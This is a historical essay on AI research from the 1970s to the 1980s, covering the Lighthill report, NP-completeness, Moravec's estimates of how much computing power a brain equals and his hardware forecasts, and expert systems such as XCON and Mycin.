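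The programs that did well relied on people to supply detailed knowledge of one subject. A program that worked out chemical structures from laboratory measurements was no help in proving theorems, so its success did not bring general intelligence nearer. Lighthill knew of one impressive exception, Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, which discussed simulated toy blocks in ordinary English and rearranged them. He praised it in a postscript but cautioned against generalizing from a single success.

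McCarthy protested that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that the purpose of heuristics was to reduce it. He conceded that some people had been "briefly over-optimistic" about general-purpose heuristics. He also agreed that programs needed a great deal of knowledge, but he saw this as a research problem because nobody yet knew how to represent everyday facts in a computer so that a program could use them. Lighthill had contrasted AI's record with that of ordinary engineering, which had produced automatic landing systems for aircraft. McCarthy answered that those systems relied on radio signals and a runway guaranteed to be clear. He argued that AI would be needed to land on a dirt strip with cows and potholes, or to drive a car in an uncontrolled environment, which he thought was harder still and far from fully solved.

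Chess later showed that both men had overstated their cases. McCarthy expected master-level play to require programs that recognised patterns as strong players do, and he bet £250 that a much better program would exist by 1978. He lost the bet, but a few years later Belle reached master level mainly by searching faster. Faster computers can therefore overcome a combinatorial explosion if good play needs only a limited search. Proving a hard theorem, however, may need a chain of reasoning far longer than any computer can find by trial.

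McCarthy criticized his own field as severely as Lighthill had. He complained of a "look ma, no hands" disease, in which someone gets a computer to do something new and publishes the fact without explaining how the program works or what can be learned from it. He also blamed inventors of supposedly universal methods for publishing predictions that could come true only if the methods really were universal. He thought AI had progressed perhaps faster than most social sciences and more slowly than many physical sciences.

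### What NP-completeness added

Lighthill argued from experience, but in 1971 and 1972 the computer scientists Stephen Cook and Richard Karp had begun to analyze such difficulties mathematically.

Suppose a college has to fit its exams into three sessions so that no student has two exams at once. A finished timetable is easy to check but may be hard to find. Each exam can go into any of the three sessions, so 20 exams allow 3 to the power 20, or about 3.5 billion, timetables. A computer that tries a million timetables a second needs about an hour to try them all, but for 40 exams it needs 385,000 years. Buying ten computers instead of one would let the college handle only two more exams in the same time.

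Clever programs skip most of the possibilities, but in the worst cases the running time of every known method still grows exponentially with the number of exams. The timetable problem is NP-complete, which means its answers are quick to check and a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every other problem with quickly checked answers. A method counts as fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Thousands of problems in scheduling, packing and logic are NP-complete. Nobody has found a fast method for any of them despite decades of work, so most computer scientists believe none exists, although nobody has proved it.

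According to Michael Wooldridge's history of AI, which Haigh quotes, AI researchers applied this theory to their own model problems in planning, reasoning, learning and game playing, and the key ones seemed to be NP-complete or worse. Chess, when extended to boards of any size, is one of the worse ones. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that the time needed for perfect play grows exponentially with the size of the board.

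NP-completeness made it unlikely that one general method could solve every case quickly and exactly. More money could not have removed the obstacle, because a bigger budget only lets a program handle slightly larger problems. But the theory does not rule out human-level AI. People cannot solve large NP-complete problems quickly either, and they manage with answers that are good enough. The theory also concerns worst cases, and many practical cases are much easier. Since the 1990s, programs used in chip design have routinely solved logic problems with many thousands of variables, although the general problem is NP-complete.

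The theory therefore changed which research was worth funding. Running general searches on larger computers would soon have stopped helping, whereas methods that exploit the structure of typical cases could have produced results. In 1977 McCarthy rightly put ideas before resources when he said that AI required "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first. He thought it would take between five and 500 years.

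### What Britain lost

The Freddy project lost its funding in February 1973, two months before the SRC published the report, but Lighthill's text had already been circulating in government for months. Eleven American researchers, including Nils Nilsson of SRI, wrote to Flowers about the report in May. In June Lighthill debated Michie, McCarthy and the psychologist Richard Gregory on BBC television, but the decision on Freddy was not reversed.

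Michie's department produced nearly 80 papers, books and theses between 1968 and 1973. He recalled that the collapse of funding forced trained researchers to leave, and that most found posts abroad. According to a history that Muehlhauser quotes, the government ended support for AI in all but two universities. But only Edinburgh and Sussex had large groups to begin with, so the closures were probably less extensive than this suggests. Research continued at both universities, and in 1975 members of the Freddy team published two papers on automatic assembly.

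Lighthill gave a different account in 1982, after two Cambridge scientists reviewed the field for the SRC's successor. He claimed that his report had helped AI flourish at Edinburgh by changing how the university organised it, "while Michie moved to the sidelines". There had been real quarrels at Edinburgh, and Lighthill blamed them for the departures of Gregory and Longuet-Higgins. But Gregory had left in 1970, before the report. The reviewers also recommended a "significant upgrading" of Edinburgh's staff and facilities, which suggests that the university had been short of both.

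The government returned to AI on a large scale only with the Alvey programme of the 1980s, whose officials called the subject "intelligent knowledge-based systems" to avoid the discredited name. Michie thought the new name did practical harm because machine learning did not fit it. His example was rule induction, in which a program works out an expert's rules from the expert's past decisions, so the expert does not have to state them. Companies were making money from it by 1990 without government help. Michie had long promoted the method himself, but his example is at least a specific result that British funding could have produced sooner.

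Martin Lam, whose article Michie was answering, argued that the cuts could not have held AI back much, because researchers in other countries carried on and did not produce the results that Lighthill had doubted. Michie replied that Britain had done a substantial share of the world's best AI research in 1973 and had thrown away ten years of investment. Both points can be true, since Britain lost people and a promising robot project, but American groups with far more money did not build general-purpose robots in the following years.

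### How ARPA's money changed

AI research in the United States depended on one sponsor, ARPA, which reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined. Most of the money went to MIT and Stanford. The agency chose groups it knew, without holding a formal competition or requiring a list of promised results. J. C. R. Licklider, the first head of its computing office, had taught at MIT and gave it generous grants. He then rejoined its faculty to run Project MAC, and later returned to ARPA for a second term.

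Licklider did not count on human-level AI arriving soon. In 1960 he had written that people and computers working in partnership would matter more for perhaps fifteen years, though he added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". His informal methods worked very well for time-sharing, computer graphics and networks. But they also left the AI laboratories vulnerable to cuts, because the laboratories had few other sponsors, needed expensive computers and had little to sell.

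Congress restricted military research funding through the Mansfield Amendment, section 203 of the military procurement act for the 1970 fiscal year. From November 1969, the whole Defense Department could no longer pay for research without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function". The next act, in October 1970, required only a "potential relationship" to a military function, in the opinion of the Secretary of Defense. ARPA added "Defense" to its name in 1972, becoming DARPA. Accounts often misdate the amendment. Haigh, for example, dates it to 1973 and says that it prohibited ARPA from funding work without a direct military use.

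ARPA began its speech programme in 1971, after both versions of the law had passed, so the law alone cannot explain a shortage in the mid-1970s. The lasting change was in how the agency managed its money. Officials wanted military reasons for funding research and measurable targets, and the National Science Foundation took on more of the basic research. George Heilmeier, who ran DARPA from 1975 to 1977, pressed the AI laboratories especially hard to show what their work would do for the armed forces. Haigh gives no yearly figures for ARPA's AI spending, so the size of any cut is uncertain.

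### Was it a winter?

Haigh argues that AI had no winter in the 1970s. Membership of SIGART, the AI group within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), roughly doubled to 1,241 between 1969 and 1973, then reached 3,500 by the middle of 1978. The ACM as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978, when one member in eleven belonged to SIGART. Nearly a thousand people registered for the main international AI conference in 1977. The phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common in books.

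These figures are strong evidence that interest in AI did not collapse, but weak evidence about whether the leading laboratories lost money or machines. Anyone in the ACM could join SIGART, and joining did not provide a grant or time on a large computer. If funding had stayed level while the number of researchers grew as fast as SIGART's membership, each researcher would have had about a third as much funding in 1978 as in 1973. Haigh concedes that any slowdown at DARPA would have hurt the elite laboratories most. He adds that their members wrote the memoirs and gave the keynote speeches, which may be why the field remembers their troubles as having affected everyone.

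Counting mentions in books is a weaker test. Books that attacked AI also used the phrase, and its use stopped growing in the mid-1960s, when ARPA funding was most generous.

Other evidence supports Haigh on the United States. Nilsson, who worked at one of the affected laboratories, acknowledged that the Mansfield Amendment and the Lighthill report caused difficulties for basic research, but he thought the promise of useful applications had kept total funding up. He called the years from about 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes". The computer designer Danny Hillis recalled finding MIT's AI laboratory in "explosive growth" when he arrived as a student in 1974. By the time he joined it a few years later, the mood had changed because methods that worked in simple demonstrations failed on larger problems. This would be expected if the difficulty of the problems was slowing the work more than a shortage of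 money was.

In Britain, funding for AI and confidence in it fell sharply, and confidence stayed low for almost a decade. In the United States, the best-known laboratories faced stricter funding terms and may have lost money, but the rest of the field grew. The term "first AI winter" therefore fits Britain but is misleading when applied to the whole field.

More money in the 1970s would have done little for general problem solving, because researchers lacked methods that worked on large problems. The cuts may have set British robotics back several years, but they probably delayed AI worldwide by a few years at most.

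## Robot vision and thirty years of slow computers

Robots like Freddy had to see what they were handling. A television camera gives a computer a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each point in the picture. A program has to work out from these numbers where one object ends and the next begins, what the objects are and how far away they are. People do this without noticeable effort, and early researchers allowed little time to program it.

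### A summer project and a five-hour crossing

In July 1966, *The Summer Vision Project* (Papert, 1966) set goals for a vision program that the summer workers in MIT's AI group would write. By the end of July, the program was supposed to pick out non-overlapping balls, bricks and cylinders against a plain background, with each face a single colour or texture. In August the group would move on to patterned surfaces, such as a cigarette packet with writing on it, and then to tools and cups. The final goal was to name the objects.

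Papert divided the work among about ten people. Some wrote functions to measure colour and texture, some to group similar neighbouring points into regions, and some to trace the outline of each region and describe its shape. The program would then compare these descriptions with models written by hand. For example, the outline of a cylinder's curved side has four parts: a straight line, an outward curve, a second line parallel to the first, and an inward curve.

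Papert promised only "a significant part of a visual system", though people often retell his summer project as an attempt to solve vision. He did hope to get from plain bricks to cups in two months. Cups are much harder, because the outline changes with the viewing angle, the handle may be out of sight, and shadows and reflections produce edges where no object ends. Erdil (2024) writes in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* that programs did not match people at marking each cat in a photograph until the 2010s.

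The Stanford Cart showed how much computing even crude vision needed. It was a robot the size of a card table, with a television camera and a radio link to a large computer. Stanford engineers built it in the early 1960s to study how to drive a lunar vehicle from Earth, and the AI laboratory later acquired it. An early program that steered it slowly along a white line stretched the laboratory's PDP-6 computer to its limit and worked only occasionally.

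By 1979 Hans Moravec, then a graduate student, had a program that could drive the Cart across a cluttered room. He describes it in his thesis, *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World* (Moravec, 1980). At each stop the camera slid sideways and took pictures from different positions. The program picked out distinctive points, such as the corners of objects, and looked for the same points in the other pictures. Near points shift more between pictures than far ones do:

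distance = focal length × camera movement ÷ shift in the picture.

A point two metres away therefore shifts twice as far as one four metres away. The program used these distances to plan a path, drove the Cart one metre and repeated the process. Each metre took ten to fifteen minutes, and a 20-metre course took about five hours. According to Carnegie Mellon's *Stanford Cart in 1979*, the program tracked only a few dozen points and blundered every few tens of metres.

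On an outdoor run the Cart swerved around two obstacles and hit a third. The program lost track of the Cart's position, partly because shadows moved while the computer was working. A faster computer would have reduced this problem, but Moravec thought that sensors reporting the steering angle and wheel turns would almost certainly have saved the run.

The Cart's builders also lost a lot of time to poor equipment. Moravec and an earlier student spent 27 months between them building and repairing television transmitters. A commercial transmitter cost $4,000. That was less than their salaries for those months, but about ten times what the laboratory had ever spent on Cart hardware.

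### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or checkers, but that making them see and move as well as a one-year-old was difficult or impossible. This contrast is called Moravec's paradox. He attributed it to evolution, which has been improving animals' sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. Seeing and moving seem simple, as Michie had already observed, because people are so good at them.

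Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, explained that the first computers seemed so powerful because researchers compared them with people at arithmetic, one of the things people do worst. A computer adds numbers with almost the fewest switches possible, while a person uses tens of billions of neurons that evolved for other purposes and manages about one digit a second. A brain rewired into 10 billion arithmetic circuits, each doing 100 calculations a second, would outperform an early computer about a millionfold. Researchers saw a machine do the work of thousands of clerks and concluded that it had power to spare.

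The paradox is less well supported as a general law. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, a critical essay, points out that nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks. Noughts and crosses is easy for both people and computers, and predicting share prices is hard for both, but AI researchers rarely discuss such cases because they find them uninteresting. The essay also argues that computers reason well only in closed worlds with fixed rules, and that open-ended reasoning has been hard for them too.

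Erdil keeps the evolutionary explanation, in which a skill must be old, but adds that doing it better must also have helped animals survive and reproduce. He also suggests that people misjudge difficulty because they call a task easy if everyone does it about equally well. Nearly everyone can pick up a cup and few people can play master-level chess, so chess looks harder. This explains the early forecasts about vision even if the paradox does not hold for every task.

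### What the founders assumed about their machines

In their 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop, McCarthy, Minsky, Shannon and Nathaniel Rochester of IBM conceded that existing computers might be too slow and have too little memory to simulate many of the brain's higher functions. But they thought the major obstacle was that nobody could write programs that took full advantage of those computers, not "lack of machine capacity".

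Moravec attacked this assumption while working on the Cart in McCarthy's laboratory. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (Moravec, 1976), he estimated that the brain had about a million times the power of a PDP-10, and argued that the shortage of computing power was distorting the whole field. He compared AI to flight, which is extremely difficult with a weak engine and much easier with a strong one. He thought researchers were spending years looking for methods that needed little computation, which might not exist, when they could have tried methods that needed a lot and improved them. In his view, his colleagues avoided the subject partly because admitting the shortage might make AI look impractical and lose them funding. He also accused leading researchers of snobbery for looking down on engineering while hoping to find laws of intelligence, as physicists find laws of nature.

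McCarthy disagreed in a short reply, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"* (McCarthy, 1976). He believed that existing computers, if programmed well enough, could reach human-level intelligence and perhaps human-level vision. He doubted that the ideas of the time would be enough even on a machine a billion times faster. But he accepted that the shortest path to AI might well include Moravec's millionfold increase.

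His best argument used Moravec's own figures. Moravec had estimated that human vision applies about a thousand simple operations to each image, and that a PDP-10 needed 160 seconds to apply one of them to a picture of a million points. A PDP-10 would therefore need 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours, to process one picture completely, and the newer KL-10 would need about nine hours. Moravec had already used several times 44 hours of computer time, so if speed was all he lacked, he should have been able to show a computer understanding one picture very slowly.

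McCarthy was right that Moravec lacked a program as well as a fast computer. But a slow computer makes the right program harder to find, because researchers find programs by testing them. At 44 hours a picture, one test on a thousand pictures would have taken five years.

### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

Moravec developed the argument in his 1998 paper on when computers would match the brain. By his account, computers in general became about 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but the power available to a typical AI program hardly rose above 1 MIPS.

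In the 1950s AI researchers used some of the largest computers in existence. Their budgets then shrank relative to the price of the best machines, and during the 1970s most of them made do with ageing PDP-10s. Funding improved in the early 1980s, but more groups were sharing it. Laboratories bought $100,000 VAX computers, then $10,000 workstations, and by 1990 a cheap personal computer cost $1,000. All of these ran at about 1 MIPS, so over thirty years researchers had gained cheaper and more numerous computers instead of faster ones. Moravec blamed this mainly on necessity, but also on habit and a lingering belief that the early machines should have been fast enough. Weapons laboratories, by contrast, kept buying new supercomputers.

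After 1990 there was no reason to buy anything cheaper, and the power available to each program began to double every year. It reached 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998. Moravec listed what vision programs could do at each level of power:

| Speed | What a vision program could do |
|---|---|
| 1 MIPS | Follow a white line, or a white spot on a mottled background |
| 10 MIPS | Follow complicated grey patches, as in guided missiles and early self-driving vans |
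| 100 MIPS | Follow less predictable features, such as roads |
| 1,000 MIPS | Build a rough three-dimensional picture of the surroundings |
| 10,000 MIPS | Find solid objects in clutter |

The last line extrapolated from programs that took about an hour at 10 MIPS and would take under four seconds at 10,000. Moravec also thought that faster machines changed how people wrote programs. At 1 MIPS, careful hand-coding gave the best results. At 100 MIPS, a program could weigh many possible interpretations, with so many adjustable settings that learning them from examples worked better than setting them by hand. Programs that read printed text, for example, relied on hand-made detectors for parts of letters in the late 1980s, while later ones learned the letters from examples.

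Faster computers also helped with mathematical proofs. In 1996 a program called EQP proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. It ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer and would have needed nearly five years at 1 MIPS.

The Cart took ten minutes per metre at 1 MIPS, or about 600 million instructions, which a 1,000-MIPS computer can carry out in 0.6 seconds. By 2000 Moravec's laboratory had robots with 1,000 MIPS, and they could take in more than one view a second and build much denser maps than the Cart's. But in 1992 his group had found programming tricks that cut the computation needed for such maps by a factor of a hundred. Better programming therefore contributed as much to this result as nearly seven doublings of computer speed, and the table does not show the two effects separately.

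### How much computing is a brain worth?

To estimate how far computers still had to go, Moravec started with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Besides sensing light, it detects edges and movement, and robot vision programs do roughly the same job. The retina reports on about a million points in the image, and a program needed about 100 instructions for each detection. This has to happen about ten times a second:

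1,000,000 × 100 × 10 = 1 billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.

The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so the whole brain would need

1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS.

Moravec thought Deep Blue supported this figure. If Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess, a machine with the equivalent of 3 million MIPS should play about as well as he did. But Moravec chose that fraction because it was plausible and had not measured it, so the match with Kasparov is weak evidence.

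The economist Robin Hanson and Anders Sandberg, who later worked on brain simulation, were among those who discussed the paper with Moravec in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson, Sandberg and others, 1998). Sandberg doubted that the retina was typical, because it is thin and highly specialised. He noted that the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, and concluded that Moravec's estimate might be ten to a hundred times too low. But a smaller multiplier gives a lower total, so this would make Moravec's estimate too high.

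Sandberg's other calculation did support a higher figure. He assumed that the cortex, the brain's outer layer, contains about 100 million groups of neurons, each connected to 1 per cent of the others, for a total of about 100 trillion connections. At 100 signals a second per connection and one instruction per signal, the total is 10 billion MIPS. Moravec answered that the number of signals is a poor measure of how much useful computation they perform. He also preferred volume to neuron counts, because one large neuron may do the work of many small ones.

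In 1999 Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, reached about the same figure as Sandberg and forecast human-level AI for 2029, according to Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story*. Joe Carlsmith compared several methods in a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy and gave a range of 10 trillion to 100,000 trillion floating-point operations a second. He thought 1,000 trillion was more likely than not to be enough. Erdil multiplied the brain's 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, by 1 to 100 firings a second.

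The table counts one instruction as one floating-point operation, which is only roughly right. It includes two earlier estimates that Moravec recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004).

| Estimate | Basis | Operations a second | MIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1970s | Switching in neurons | 10¹² | 1 million |
| Moravec, mid-1980s | Retina, scaled by number of neurons | 10¹³ | 10 million |
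| Moravec, 1998 | Retina, scaled by volume | 10¹⁴ | 100 million |
| Sandberg, 1998 | Signals between groups of neurons | 10¹⁶ | 10 billion |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | Several methods | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | 10 million to 100 billion |
| Erdil, 2024 | Synapse firings | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ | 100 million to 10 billion |

The estimates differ by a factor of up to 100,000. But even the lowest is a million times the speed of the computers that AI researchers used until 1990. If a machine needed anything like the brain's processing power to do what people do, human-level AI was impossible on those computers.

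### Fewer researchers with faster machines

Hanson asked whether progress depended on the typical researcher's computer or on the fastest one that any researcher could use. If it depended on the typical computer, the field could have advanced faster by dismissing most researchers and giving the rest supercomputers. If it depended on the fastest, Moravec needed to show how fast that computer was, and he had reported only typical ones. The question is a fair one for the early robots. Rodney Brooks, who had helped Moravec with the Cart, pointed out in *Intelligence without reason* that the robots' computers did not have to fit on board, so researchers could have used the largest available.

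Moravec replied that AI researchers could never afford a supercomputer, and that all the "few millions" spent over decades would not have bought a serious one. This understates their budgets. ARPA was giving Project MAC alone about $2 million a year or more, though only part of it went to AI. A Cray-1, the leading supercomputer of 1976, cost about $8 million and was roughly a hundred times as fast as a PDP-10. A national AI centre could have bought one if ARPA had made it a priority.

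Moravec's experience with special hardware was more persuasive. A few AI laboratories had the Connection Machine, which linked thousands of small processors. In 1992 he tried half a dozen ways of running his mapping program on one with 4,096 processors, but they spent so long exchanging data that he never got more than about 40 MIPS, which two ordinary workstations like the one on his desk could have matched.

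Moravec estimated that giving 99 per cent of the field's equipment to 1 per cent of its laboratories would have made each of those laboratories a hundred times as powerful. That would have put them about seven years ahead if computing power doubled every year, as it did in the 1990s, or thirteen years ahead at the earlier rate of one doubling every two years. He expected the political reaction to reduce funding by 90 per cent. Hanson pointed out that the remaining laboratories would still have had ten times their old power.

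Moravec then built a simple model. It starts with 1,000 researchers, each paid $100,000 a year and using a 100-MIPS computer that costs another $100,000 a year. Human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, and the price of computing halves every year. If the computer budget stays the same but fewer people share it, then

year of human-level AI = 20 − log₂(1,000 ÷ number of researchers).

The logarithm counts how many times the power of each researcher's computer has doubled, and each doubling saves a year.

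| Researchers | Computer budget for each | Year of human-level AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $100,000 | 20 |
| 500 | $200,000 | 19 |
| 125 | $800,000 | 17 |
| 10 | $10 million | 14 |

Moravec left out the salaries saved by dismissing people. Spending that money on computers as well would bring the date forward by up to another year.

He did not recommend the plan, because he doubted that ten people could make all the necessary discoveries in fourteen years. He thought discovery depended on trial and error and luck, so a field with more researchers had more chances to be lucky. Hanson replied that the model was incomplete, because it left out how many trials AI needed and how the number of trials depended on people and machines. If adding researchers never became less efficient, the best plan would be to stop all research until the hardware became cheap enough, then hire millions of people.

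The exchange did not settle how many researchers the field should have had. But Moravec's reply shows he did not believe computing power was all that mattered, because then ten researchers would have been enough.

### Speed or knowledge

Hanson also objected to Moravec's choice of examples. Programs for chess, image analysis, speech and handwriting had all improved as computers got faster. But many AI researchers had avoided these subjects because they seemed to need fast computers, and had chosen problems that seemed to depend on how much a program knew. Progress on those problems might not follow computer speed.

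Moravec answered that Newell, Simon and McCarthy had made "a giant mistake" by trying to copy only the conscious part of human thought. He believed that most intelligence was unconscious and needed trillions of operations a second and trillions of bytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson asked whether faster hardware would help anyone acquire that knowledge. Moravec conceded that other shortages would appear if a few researchers suddenly received enormous computers, but maintained that computing power was what limited progress at the time.

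Wlodzislaw Duch, who worked on neural networks, raised the related objection in the same discussion that speed was necessary but a program also needed the right structure, which was simple for chess and much less simple for everyday thinking. Moravec replied that a human brain is only about a thousand times as large as a mouse's, whereas AI researchers had been trying to match the human brain with about a hundred-millionth of its power.

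Later results mostly support Moravec. Programs that learn from examples can learn more on a faster computer, because it can process more text and pictures. New Savanna (2026) reposted an essay by a vision researcher who had spent months at Oxford designing networks by hand. In early 2021 a simple system beat his approach because it used far more computation in training, and he later found the same argument for computing power in Moravec's 1976 essay. But Hanson was right that knowledge was a separate limit. A fast computer in 1975 would have had little to learn from, since hardly any text or pictures were in digital form.

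### The forecast for the 2020s

Moravec's first hardware forecast was about eighteen years too early. In 1976 he wrote that within ten years a million dollars would buy a million times the power of a typical AI computer. In 2004 Virginia Tech spent about $6 million on a machine that could do 10 trillion operations a second, so a million dollars then bought slightly more power than he had forecast for 1986. He had started from too low a price, putting a computer almost as powerful as a PDP-10 at $1,000 in his 1976 essay. His 1998 paper dates that price to 1990.

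His 1998 forecast was much more accurate. He expected machines with 100 million MIPS to cost about $1,000 in the 2020s and to reach homes before 2030. Adjusted for inflation, that price was about $1,950 in early 2025. In January 2025 Nvidia launched the GeForce RTX 5090, a graphics card for home computers, at $1,999. Its peak speed is about 105 trillion ordinary floating-point operations a second, or 105 million MIPS. The price does not include the rest of the computer, and shops have often charged much more, but the forecast was still remarkably close for one made 27 years earlier.

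The forecast came true through specialised chips, while a general-purpose desktop processor of 2025 was still hundreds of times too slow. In the 1998 discussion, an engineer, Dan Clemmensen, had suggested that special hardware might provide the power sooner, and Moravec replied that its lead "may be fleeting".

The cost is much higher if the brain does more computation than Moravec thought. At launch prices, matching Sandberg's figure would take about 95 of these cards, costing $190,000, and matching the top of Carlsmith's range would take about 950, costing $1.9 million.

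Memory has also lagged. Moravec estimated that the brain stores 100 million megabytes, and he expected memory to keep growing in step with speed. The card has about 32,000 megabytes, roughly 1/3,000 of that amount. Enough fast memory to match the brain would cost at least hundreds of thousands of dollars.

His forecasts for robots were less successful. In 2000 he suggested that robots with 5,000 MIPS might do almost any simple chore by 2010. Personal computers passed that speed in the early 2000s, but no such robot was on sale in 2010 or for years afterwards, because nobody had written the software it needed.

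### Why training needs more than running

Moravec estimated from the brain how much computation it takes to run a finished mind, but a learning program also has to be trained. Running a neural network takes about two operations per weight. Training takes about six, because backpropagation adds four, and the computer has to repeat these operations for every example.

For a language model that uses all its weights for each piece of text, the totals are approximately

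running = 2 × weights × pieces of text processed

training = 6 × weights × pieces of text in the training data.

Each piece is a word or part of a word. One version of Meta's Llama 3, released in 2024, had 70 billion weights and learned from about 15 trillion pieces. A 1,000-piece answer takes about 140 trillion operations, which the RTX 5090 could do in little more than a second at full speed if the model fitted in its memory. Training the model took about 6.3 trillion trillion operations, which would take the same card nearly 2,000 years. Although each answer needs very little computation, running a popular model for millions of people can also take an enormous amount.

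Human learning takes a long time too. Erdil points out that a person of about thirty has lived for about a billion seconds. At his estimate of the brain's speed, that is between 10²³ and 10²⁵ operations, a range that includes the Llama example. A machine as fast as a brain, learning as efficiently as a person, would need thirty years to learn as much as a thirty-year-old. A thousand such machines working together perfectly could do it in about twelve days. Developers also need many attempts to find a design that works, and training runs have become far larger since 2012.

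Moravec partly foresaw this. He expected factories to train robots on supercomputers perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the robots' own computers, and then copy the results into every robot. A computer a thousand times as powerful as the RTX 5090 would take about two years to do the Llama training.

He did not apply this to his argument about cost. In the same paper he wrote that nobody would tie up a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one person when millions of people were available. But if the supercomputer trains a program that can be copied to cheaper computers, its owner gets a worker for each of them. That makes an expensive machine worth buying long before a $1,000 computer can match a brain. When David Villa, another commentator, asked why nobody made such an investment, Moravec said that it would take hundreds of millions of dollars and that few people expected it to pay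 off. He preferred to wait for cheaper hardware, because a crash project might bring AI only "a few years sooner".

Researchers could also have managed with slower computers if they had found better learning methods, as McCarthy hoped. Erdil argued in 2024 that the leading AI systems already used at least as much computation as a brain and far more data, so the brain must have better learning methods for the tasks people still did better.

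Slow computers held robot vision back for most of 1960 to 1990, and later a shortage of training data did too. A shared supercomputer in the 1970s might have produced some laboratory results about ten years earlier, but useful, affordable robots would still have required much cheaper computing.

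## Expert systems, the Fifth Generation and Cyc

While Moravec was asking for faster computers, many of his colleagues had decided that their programs mainly lacked knowledge. They turned to expert systems, which work from rules supplied by specialists. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, a former student of Herbert Simon's, led this work with programs for chemists and doctors. His group's Mycin diagnosed blood infections. The group then removed Mycin's medical rules and kept the part that did the reasoning, an empty "shell" that other people could fill with rules about their own subjects.

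In the 1980s expert systems gave AI its first large commercial market, and several governments began big computing programmes. After 1987 the market shrank and an AI winter began.

### How two rules configure a computer

The most famous expert system, XCON, checked orders for computers. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) let customers choose the parts of their VAX computers, and many orders left out something essential. DEC had tried several times to write an ordinary program that would catch these omissions, but had failed. In December 1978 John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University (not the Drew McDermott of the "AI winter" panel) took on the problem. His program, R1, later became XCON.

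Each rule has a condition and an action. McDermott (1980), in *R1*, describes the real constraints on a VAX, and two of them, slightly simplified, are enough to show how the program works:

- Rule 1: if the order has more than eight disk drives for each disk adaptor, add a disk adaptor.
- Rule 2: if the order has more than three adaptors of all kinds and no expansion cabinet, add an expansion cabinet.

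If a customer orders ten disk drives, one disk adaptor and two adaptors for slower equipment, the program compares its rules with the order, applies one that matches, and starts again.

| Cycle | Disk adaptors | All adaptors | Rule that applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | Rule 1: add a disk adaptor |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | Rule 2: add an expansion cabinet |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | None, so the program stops |

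The program inferred that this customer's ninth disk drive would require another cabinet by combining two rules that do not refer to each other. Because rules can be written independently in this way, a specialist can state them one at a time. When several rules match, the program applies the one with the most specific conditions, so a rule for a special case can override a general one.

The rules also avoided a combinatorial explosion. Configuring a VAX typically took about 1,000 steps, with an average of three possible paths at each, so there were 3 to the power 1,000 possible sequences, a number with 478 digits. XCON hardly searched, because its rules contained enough knowledge to choose an action at each step that it would not have to undo. At 150 milliseconds a cycle, a configuration took about two and a half minutes.

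### XCON's record

McDermott extracted 480 rules from DEC's specialists. In his later history of the project, *The Formative Years*, he counts about 750 in the program by September 1979, so the figure of 480 probably covers only the configuration rules. A prototype with 250 rules had already handled simple orders. He guessed that it contained half the knowledge it needed, but it contained only a third, because the special cases took twice as many rules as the basic task.

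That autumn DEC gave the program 50 recent orders and had six experts check the results. They found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix, and DEC put the program into regular use in January 1980. By 1986 it had processed 80,000 orders with 95 to 98 per cent accuracy, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, which puts the savings at $25 million a year. DEC's claim of more than $40 million included savings from a related system, according to *Communications of the ACM*, so both figures may be right.

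XCON was a clear commercial success. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its internal expert systems, a number Thomas Haigh takes from *Expert systems for configuration at Digital*, a retrospective by members of DEC's team on a decade of work. Even at $100,000 a year each, these staff would have cost about $6 million, a fraction of the savings.

R1's task was also unusually well suited to the method. McDermott and DEC had nearly begun with an older range of computers, the PDP-11, which had more than ten times as many parts and vaguer rules for combining them. He thought that if they had, DEC would probably never have adopted the program. At the 1984 panel, an audience member said he could not see any successful expert systems other than R1 and asked for examples. McDermott named several, but he did not know how much money they saved.

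### Why the rules were costly to extend

Feigenbaum held that a program with a few hundred well-chosen rules could perform as well as a highly skilled professional. By 1987, DEC's expert system XCON had 6,200 rules, and a team of 59 changed about half of them every year as new products came out. Even if the whole team had worked only on XCON, each person would still have changed about one rule a week on average.

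Changes became harder because rules affect one another. If DEC introduced a disk adaptor that could serve sixteen drives, someone would have to rewrite Rule 1, find every other rule written for eight drives, and check whether Rule 2 still added cabinets at the right time. Among 480 rules there are about 115,000 pairs that might interact, and among 6,200 there are about 19 million. Most pairs never interact, but the person changing a rule has to know which ones do. DEC eventually designed a new rule language for XCON's successor because the old program had become too difficult to change.

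Expert systems were also brittle, meaning they failed badly on cases just outside their subject. John McCarthy pointed out in 1984 that Mycin, given a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines, would recommend two weeks of an antibiotic and nothing else. The drug would kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably die of dehydration first. Mycin had no rule about this danger and no general knowledge of bodies or death from which to infer it.

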